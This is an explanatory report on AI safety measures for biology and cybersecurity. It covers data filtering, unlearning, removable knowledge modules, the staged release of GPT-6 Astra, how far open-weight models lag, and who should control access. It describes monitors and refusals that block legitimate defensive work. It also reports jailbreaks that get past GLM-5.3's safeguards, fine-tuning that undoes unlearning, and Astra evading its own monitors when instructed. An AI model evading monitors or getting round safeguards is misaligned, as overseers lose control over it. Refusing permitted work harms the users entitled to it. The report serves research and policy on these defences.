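In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. This preserved the model's useful abilities and cut its advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, leaving about two thirds of that advantage.

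Filters can also work on pieces of text smaller than a document. A document filter has to keep or discard a whole report on farming, even if only one sentence mentions a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid only the relevant tokens. Their models were too small to show an effect on dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a substitute and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

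The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, but its scores in other subjects did not fall. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

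In Rathi and Radford's experiment, a token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions roughly twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests noticeably more often. Some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it.

Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models in this experiment. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters. But both results measure the effect against an unfiltered model of the same size. The larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller ones, so a large filtered model could be more dangerous than a small unfiltered one. The leading open-weight models are also far larger than any of the models tested.

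Results for protein models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that left out viral proteins. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins only 36% as much with this filtering as without it. For other proteins, the figure was 99%. However, most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, and predictions about some other virus families were almost unaffected.

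Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. An attacker could get the data in this case, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Filtering therefore protects a model best when the missing data is scarce. This supports the proposal to restrict new data on dangerous pathogens, especially since Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a virus family to predict that family's proteins well.

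### Removing knowledge after training

A developer has to filter the training data before the most expensive part of training, so if it discovers a hazard later, it would have to start again. Unlearning methods instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations towards random values when the model processes text on the unwanted subject. Another, circuit breaking, redirects those activations so that they no longer resemble the original ones.

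Both can make a model seem to lack certain knowledge, but that knowledge tends to come back. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading unlearning methods. This suggests that the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than deleted it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared RMU with filtering and with a new method that combines filtering with suppressing medical knowledge during training. For the new method, they removed medical documents from the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

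The table shows the results for models with about a billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, so a larger increase in loss means the model lost more ability. The last column shows how much medical text it took to make the model as good as an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers.

| Method | Increase in loss on medicine | Increase in loss on biology | Medical text needed to recover |
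|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

RMU damaged medical answers the most, yet the model regained its dangerous abilities almost as quickly as one with filtering alone. How weak those abilities appear at release is therefore a poor guide to how long they will stay weak. Suppression during training made recovery about 20 times harder than filtering alone and damaged biology performance less than RMU did.

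Even so, two million tokens is only about 20 books of text, and medical papers are easy to find. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still answered medical questions worse than the filtered one, so recovery was not complete by every measure. These figures also can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested larger models on questions rather than on predicting papers.

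Unlearning can still add protection that filtering does not provide. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages containing the answers, circuit breaking stopped the models from using them, which filtering could not do. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities. A developer that also wants a full version for verified users has to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. Roland and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, developed a method called GRAM that needs only one training run. It adds small groups of neurons, called modules, to each layer of the network, with one module for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of the widened part of a layer is:

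output = *core*(*x*) + *s*₁*m*₁(*x*) + *s*₂*m*₂(*x*) + *s*₃*m*₃(*x*) + *s*₄*m*₄(*x*)

Here *x* is the input, each *m* is what one module contributes, and each *s* is 1 if the module is present and 0 if absent. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the core and the virology module to make predictions, but training adjusts mostly or only the module, so the knowledge collects there instead of spreading through the network. Since each of the four modules can be present or absent, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

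A developer could host the version with all the modules and publish a version with none. The developer would have to delete the modules from the published file, because users could easily turn a switched-off module back on.

Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code, in a model with 800 million parameters. Deleting the modules made the model almost as bad at predicting text on those subjects as if it had never seen the data, and hardly affected its performance on general text. The model also resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data. A model put through unlearning recovered nearly all of the lost ability.

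Developers can't label every training document correctly, and GRAM worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data, the filter treated the unlabelled documents as harmless, so the whole network learned from them. With GRAM, much of the knowledge in those documents still went into the right module.

An adapter, the small add-on that fine-tuning services use, can do a similar job. The developer trains the main model on filtered data, trains an adapter on the sensitive text, and keeps the adapter private. In most of the tests this worked about as well as GRAM, but performance fell when several adapters were active at once.

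Neither approach is ready for a product. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out a useful or harmful task. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions.

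### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can estimate what attackers might do with its weights by attacking the model first. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, then compared its abilities with those of other open and closed models.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model could add new biological capabilities, but still published it. Since attackers could already download models with similar scores, gpt-oss probably added little to this risk. This reasoning would not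 justify releasing a model clearly ahead of other open ones.

Developers could use this kind of test on a model that lacks a dangerous skill, by trying to restore the skill. If a leading company can't do so with its own experts, data and computers, most attackers will probably struggle too. If the company succeeds in an afternoon, the skill's absence offers little protection.

### Is cybersecurity harder to separate than biology?

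A developer can remove a dangerous skill cleanly only if it has little in common with the skills people want to keep. Some dangerous skills in biology seem to meet this condition. Marshall and colleagues, who wrote the BioTIER questions, argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, and they would exclude it from training data.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits this kind of knowledge because scientific facts are precise and a model learns them from a small number of documents. Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts.

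In practice, the boundary between dangerous and harmless knowledge is less clear. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of the documents, a sizable share, though a better classifier could reduce this. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, the loss on biology rose about a third as much as the loss on medicine. Maiwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning a filtered protein model only on non-viral proteins restored part of its ability to make predictions about viral ones.

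Cybersecurity still looks harder. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read code, work out what it does and identify where it goes wrong, and programmers want the same skills for ordinary debugging. A filter could remove hacking tutorials from the training data, but removing most code would ruin the model as a programming tool.

Recent models support this view. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the model's security skills developed along with its programming skills. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol beat the company's specialised cyber model on one test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

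The main evidence on the other side is the GRAM experiment, in which cybersecurity was one of four subjects that Roland and colleagues could remove. But a model that is bad at predicting text about security might still find a flaw by reasoning about the code it is given. A better test would be to delete the cybersecurity module from a capable model and then test the model on both finding flaws and ordinary programming. Anthropic accepts that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

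Missing facts may also matter less in cybersecurity. Someone who follows a model's bad advice in a laboratory may lose weeks before noticing the mistake. An AI agent that attacks a computer can look up the manual, try something, read the error message and try again within seconds.

Removing security skills from open models would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an open model after the July 2026 break-in, and a model without those skills might not have helped much.

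### Rules for publishing weights

Tse and colleagues' framework divides models into three zones according to their risk.

| Zone | Risk, including from altered copies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights with documentation and monitor their effects where possible |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Use staged release, vetted access or an API while deciding whether to publish |
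| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. A published model should therefore reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A model that is too risky today might become acceptable later, for example once companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders more reliably.

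Tse and colleagues call training-data filtering one of the most durable defences, but they don't want developers to rely on it alone. They also recommend publishing safety classifiers with the weights. Attackers can easily remove the classifiers, but honest users can use them to avoid accidents, and other companies can use them as a starting point for their own safeguards.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, likewise want developers to open models only in proportion to the safety they can demonstrate. They expect that most models could remain open. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, they recommend downloads for credentialed researchers, on the pattern of medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. They accept that some future models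 may be too dangerous for any open tier. (Their approved downloads would carry the same risk of leaks as other gated downloads.)

Özcan and colleagues also urge developers to invest in safeguards inside the weights, and describe unlearning as promising but early. Later experiments by Glarou and Jaggi and by Roland and colleagues give more support to methods that act during pretraining.

Neither proposal gives a formula for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar inconsistency from 2025. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure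 the danger that concerned Anthropic, so the scores alone can't show which company was right.

Removing a dangerous skill can move a model out of the red zone only if the skill is hard to restore. Suppose a model is in the red zone because of its knowledge of virology, and its developer wants to publish a version without that knowledge. If a skilled person could restore it for $100 with public data, the restored copies would be in the red zone, so the developer should not publish the weights. If restoring it would take years of unpublished laboratory work, the reduced version could be in the green zone, even though the full model must stay under controlled access.

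## What does releasing a model in stages gain if rivals soon catch up?

A developer that can't separate a dangerous skill from a model's useful ones can still decide when people get the model. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and watches what happens between the steps. Early users can reveal mistakes while those are still easy to correct. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare, for example by repairing software before attackers have a tool that finds its flaws. A competitor that releases a similar model can cut that time short, but the developer keeps what it has learned.

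### GPT-2

OpenAI set the pattern for staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to produce spam and fake news. It published the smallest version in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In the meantime it shared the larger versions with outside researchers and built a program to detect the model's writing.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but OpenAI considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. The stages therefore produced some knowledge, but nobody can say how much harm they prevented without knowing how many people would have misused the full model had it been released in February. In August, before the last stage, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the largest model, trained with about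 $50,000 worth of computing.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

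On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule this out for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Because Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In another test, it built an attack that escaped from a well-protected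 browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with stronger safeguards:

- OpenAI trained the model to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On accounts that OpenAI considers riskier, the model refuses a broader range of requests.
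- Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that staff first used Astra under restricted access, and that OpenAI based the monitors for customers on those it had used during this internal stage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers instruct it to.

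At launch, the general version of GPT-6 Astra would do defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems, but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to members of Daybreak Blue, its main tier for verified defenders. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November.

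These limits also block legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that the limits will stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The monitors can also interrupt work unrelated to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. A company that left an agent updating its accounting software overnight through the API might find in the morning that the agent had stopped after an hour.

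OpenAI said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It also has a commercial reason to reduce that friction, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

The August delay gave OpenAI time to build safeguards, but it did little to get software repaired, because defenders in general couldn't use Astra during those weeks. The defenders' head start began only when the testers got access.

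A developer also learns more about usability problems than about attackers from a small, trusted group of testers, and can easily miss rare problems. If 1,000 testers use a model without a serious incident, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because there would be a 5% chance of seeing no incidents at that rate. Among a million users, the same rate would mean about 3,000 incidents.

### What is a head start worth?

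The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The gain from staged release is roughly the length of that window in months multiplied by how much defenders repair per month.

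Suppose a program contains 3,000 serious flaws that a new model can find, and assume the following:

- With the model, the program's maintainers repair 400 flaws a month. Without it, they repair 30.
- Each repair takes a month to reach users.
- An equally good open-weight model appears after six months, and everyone can use it from then on.
- Attackers can exploit any remaining flaw as soon as they have such a model.

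The repair rates are close to Firefox's. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

One flaw that attackers can exploit for one month counts as one flaw-month. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once without effective safeguards, attackers can exploit all 3,000 flaws for the first month. Repairs then reach users at 400 a month, so the last flaw disappears after another 7.5 months. The total is 3,000 + ½ × 3,000 × 7.5 = 14,250 flaw-months.

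If the maintainers have the model six months before attackers do, 2,000 repairs have reached users by the time the open model appears. Repairs for the other 1,000 flaws reach users over the next 2.5 months, so the total exposure is ½ × 1,000 × 2.5 = 1,250 flaw-months, 91% less than without the head start.

The result is very different for maintainers who don't get early access, or if some attackers already have an equally good model.

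| Release | Flaw-months if attackers must wait six months for an equal model | Flaw-months if attackers have an equal model from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 14,250 | 14,250 |
| Restricted, and the maintainers have access | 1,250 | 14,250 |
| Restricted, and the maintainers lack access | About 12,800 | About 30,400 |

Restricting access hardly helps the excluded maintainers in the first case, and it more than doubles their exposure in the second. People who disagree about staged release mostly disagree about which of these cases describes most of the world's software.

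Small changes in timing also matter. Exposure for maintainers with access rises from 1,250 to 4,050 flaw-months if the open model arrives after four months instead of six, or if repairs take three months to reach users instead of one. If the maintainers can repair only 100 flaws a month even with the model, the head start reduces their exposure by 35% rather than 91%. The example shows what the gain depends on but not how large it is, because real attackers don't find every flaw immediately and new code brings new flaws.

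### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks with many steps. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made similar comparisons, and the research organisation Epoch AI publishes its estimates on its *Open-weight models* page.

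| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
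| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

All the estimates put the lag at a matter of months, but they don't show a clear trend. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, and its latest tests show a shorter one. Epoch AI's estimate for overall ability was about three months in October 2025 and has since risen slightly. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI treats results from them as weaker evidence than results from its short tasks.

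A lag measured on past models may not apply after a sudden jump. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though it was unclear how much better it was at finding them. At the earlier pace, rivals would have needed well over half a year to match it. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its own figures whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

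Rival models with advanced cyber capabilities appeared sooner than the six to twelve months Anthropic had predicted in June. By late September, five months after the company announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models had "now arrived". Their example was Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits on its own.

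Epoch AI's October estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 does not equal Mythos Preview. The estimated lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3, which came out in August, level with models from the beginning of the year, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Both assessments can be right, because a model may acquire the skill that made Anthropic cautious without matching Mythos on harder tasks, so the window can close for some targets but not others.

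Defenders need to be ready by the time attackers can use an ability freely, which may be later than when a rival first has it. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, but OpenAI could refuse requests and ban accounts. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI just tried again a few times.

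Open-weight models are also cheap to use. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can shorten the window by copying a closed model. It sends the model many requests, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. OpenAI reported a campaign of this kind in September 2026. Staged release offers some protection because the copier can learn only from the answers it collects. A model that only a few vetted partners can use is hard to copy at scale, and a general version that refuses to write exploits doesn't supply examples of them. But the copier can still collect good answers about ordinary programming, and training on those may improve its model's security skills too.

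Rivals can also catch up without copying. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for the model's strength is that Z.ai is very good at what it does. Preventing all copying might therefore delay rivals, but it wouldn't stop them from eventually catching up.

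### Do repairs reach users in time?

The median time companies took to patch critical bugs rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon figures cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The article also quotes a security researcher whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public.

A published patch can even help attackers at first, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then attack people who haven't updated. Security specialists call the time between a patch's publication and its arrival on users' devices the patch gap. Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview a set of 18 recent Firefox patches and a set of 21 Windows kernel patches, and the model built eight working exploits from each. SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours,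 while Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of the devices that an organisation manages.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI then showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do something similar. They had it study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. For about $1,000 per release, the model built attacks that could read any file on a Firefox user's computer when the user merely opened a web page.

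The attacks worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each one, according to a Russian account, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Each attack also escaped the browser's sandbox through an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed even though the researchers spent about $100,000.

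Fixing more flaws before rivals catch up isn't enough, because attackers can use each public repair to locate the flaw. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). That helps less when a model can work out the flaw from the changed code. Software makers could gain more by sending repairs to users as soon as they publish the changed code.

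Many flaws also stay secret during the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix them. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's objection that this practice assumes nobody else has found the same flaw. That assumption becomes less safe as more people use models that can find the flaw.

### Does restriction help defenders or slow them down?

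Supporters of restriction can point to the flaws that defenders found during their head start. Fasano and colleagues say it let Glasswing partners find thousands before attackers had similar models. Firefox is the strongest example because Mozilla also fixed the flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* reports that 180 of the 271 flaws Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150 were of high severity. Attackers with GLM-5.3 can't use those flaws against anyone who has updated Firefox.

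Mozilla attributes the change both to more capable models and to its own better methods of directing them and filtering their results, so early access doesn't fully explain it. A less practised team might have gained much less from the same model.

Critics of restriction argue that it leaves most defenders waiting while determined attackers find other tools. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* contends that defenders can't safely depend on a few companies for access and also need open-weight models. It also points out that attackers choose the cheapest reliable route. In Verizon's 2025 data, attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches and through stolen or misused login details in 22%. Withholding a model that writes exploits does little to prevent attacks that use login details, though attackers might turn to exploits more often if a model made them cheap.

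Even companies that restrict their models accept part of this criticism. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting advanced abilities to a few organisations.

Open models can strengthen defence too, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in showed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their defences in a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics. His objection is convincing for organisations that update slowly, but it also means a head start of a few months will do little for those hospitals unless someone helps them install the repairs.

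The current evidence favours restriction for widely used software whose maintainers have early access and ship updates quickly. It is much weaker for the many organisations outside the programmes. Four kinds of data would help to settle how common each case is:

- **How many flaws different models find in common.** Researchers could run GLM-5.3 on a version of Firefox from before the spring repairs and count how many of the 271 flaws it finds.
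- **Attacks on included and excluded organisations.** If the head start worked, attacks through software flaws should rise less among organisations with early access after a comparable open model appears. A fair comparison would have to allow for their better security teams.
- **When attackers get the ability.** Investigators could record which models attackers used, and whether exploits became faster or more common before the open model came out.
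- **Work that defenders lost.** Developers could publish how often they refused legitimate requests, and whether those users found another model or gave up.

The first of these could also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose GLM-5.3 found 200 flaws in the old version, and 100 of them were among the 271. If both models searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the total would be about 271 × 200 / 100 = 542, and Mozilla would have repaired half of them. If only 10 overlapped, the estimate would be 5,420, leaving more than 5,000 unrepaired flaws for attackers to find. Real models probably find the same easy flaws, so the true total would tend to be higher than these estimates.

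### Publishing the weights later

A staged release can end with the developer publishing the weights. In August, for example, Z.ai announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable cyber models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

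The two-week delay was about a third of the median time companies took to patch a critical bug in 2025. The partners may have found important flaws, but few organisations could have installed many repairs before the weights came out. Fasano and colleagues also got past the safeguards easily, which suggests that the delay didn't make the safeguards strong.

A developer could instead wait to publish a model's weights until particular defences exist, as Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models allows. In cybersecurity, the developer could host the model, let defenders use it to find flaws in common software, and wait until most users had installed the fixes. It would then fine-tune the model as an attacker might and test it against the updated software. If the model now found few serious flaws, or if an equally capable open model already existed, publishing the weights would add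 little risk.

In the worked example, the last repair reaches users after 8.5 months if the maintainers fix 400 flaws a month, and after 31 months if they fix 100. Open-weight models would probably have caught up by then in either case. The published model would no longer be among the best, but its users would still get the other benefits of open weights.

Waiting for every device to be safe would mean never publishing, because some old equipment receives no updates. The developer would have to decide how much remaining exposure to accept, and would have a commercial reason to keep postponing that decision.

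Delaying a release helps less in biology than in software, because nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system the way Mozilla fixes one in a browser. Governments and companies could use the time to improve the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or develop vaccines, but these defences usually take years, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading models.

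## Who should decide who gets access?

If only some people can use a model, somebody has to choose them. The developer usually does this, but an independent body or a government could do it instead. When a developer publishes the weights, nobody chooses the users. It matters who chooses even if everyone agrees on the rules, because most rules leave room for judgement, and a reviewer may favour applicants who are familiar, friendly or from the same country.

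### Developers

A developer knows its model better than anyone else, sees how people use it, and can close an account within minutes. It can also change its rules quickly. Anthropic, for example, went from the small Glasswing group to a three-tier programme in about six months, which is probably faster than an outside committee would have managed.

But a developer also has products to sell and a reputation to protect. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) used company documents and interviews to examine how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection treated outside researchers. The Mozilla Foundation supported the study. Companies have since changed their programmes, but they still have these conflicts of interest.

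Most of the application forms asked for a research plan. A company needs the plan to screen applicants, but can also use it to turn down research that might embarrass the company. For example, Anthropic offered ten researchers access through a US government pilot that distributes donated computing resources, but they had to work on climate change, and evaluations of Claude were out of scope. Anthropic's own programme did support safety research. While artists were suing Midjourney over copyright, the company repeatedly deleted the accounts of researchers testing whether its image generator copied protected works.

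Companies also tended to choose people like their own staff. OpenAI acknowledged that the 50 outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release were mostly English-speaking academics with ties to the United States, Canada and Britain. Its later open call asked for more variety, but it didn't publish the names of those it accepted. Longpre and colleagues, who proposed the safe harbour for researchers, reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants. That impression doesn't prove favouritism, but OpenAI didn't reply to unsuccessful applicants to its research programme, so they couldn't find out why it had refused them.

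Developers can be slow too. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process a research application, and Anthropic considered applications once a month. Longpre and colleagues found that applications were backlogged, partly because companies assigned few staff to review them.

A company can sometimes control the setting instead of choosing who gets access. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere let any attendee test their models on secure laptops, without the usual account moderation. Harrington and Vermeulen report that 2,244 people took part. Controlling the setting works for short tests of ordinary behaviour, but not for projects that take months or need access to a dangerous ability.

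### Independent bodies

Harrington and Vermeulen argue that developers shouldn't have the last word on which researchers get privileged access. They want an independent body to vet researchers, distribute free or cheap API access, and authorise the use of models and internal documents. They discuss several designs, which leave the developer different amounts of power:

- Liang and colleagues proposed a review board for foundation models in their 2022 essay on release norms. A researcher would tell the board the goals of the project, the access it needs and how it deals with ethical concerns. The board, with members from universities, industry, civil society and affected groups, would then advise the developer, which could still refuse.
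- Longpre and colleagues suggested giving several organisations their own API keys to share with researchers they trust. A researcher whom one organisation rejects could try another. But each organisation would be responsible for misuse, so it might avoid people it doesn't know.
- The EU's Digital Services Act goes furthest. It requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers data for studies of systemic risks. A platform can object only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A similar law could cover foundation models.

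The UK AI Security Institute's early experience supports the case for a law. In 2023, leading companies agreed to let the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, test their models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released new models without giving it access. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, companies worried about setting a precedent for other countries. They also complained that the institute hadn't explained its tests, how long they would take or how it would give feedback. Google and Anthropic later allowed some testing. A body without legal powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it checks, and it gives them a reason to refuse if it keeps its methods secret.

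Independent bodies also need time and experts, who are scarce. A board that meets monthly could approve research projects or set the rules for a cybersecurity programme, but it couldn't help a hospital that needs access during an attack. That decision has to stay with someone who is available at any hour, with the board reviewing it later.

### Three tiers run by regulators

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give outside bodies a much larger role. National AI safety institutes would put every AI system in one of three tiers and oversee who may use it. An international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet.

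| Tier | Purpose | Who may use the system | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| 2, AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Sometimes |
| 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most demanding and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with a record of every use | No |

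The regulator rates each system on four axes:

- **Capability.** Computing power used in training and benchmark scores give a rough idea. Tests of dangerous abilities count most at the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- **Autonomy.** The scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment.
- **Consequences.** A system for biological design or for running critical infrastructure rates higher than an equally capable general one.
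- **Usage and safety.** The regulator considers what the developer offers the system for and how safely it has behaved, including whether its safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

Each axis points to a tier, and the highest one decides: *T* = max(*T*_capability, *T*_autonomy, *T*_consequences, *T*_usage).

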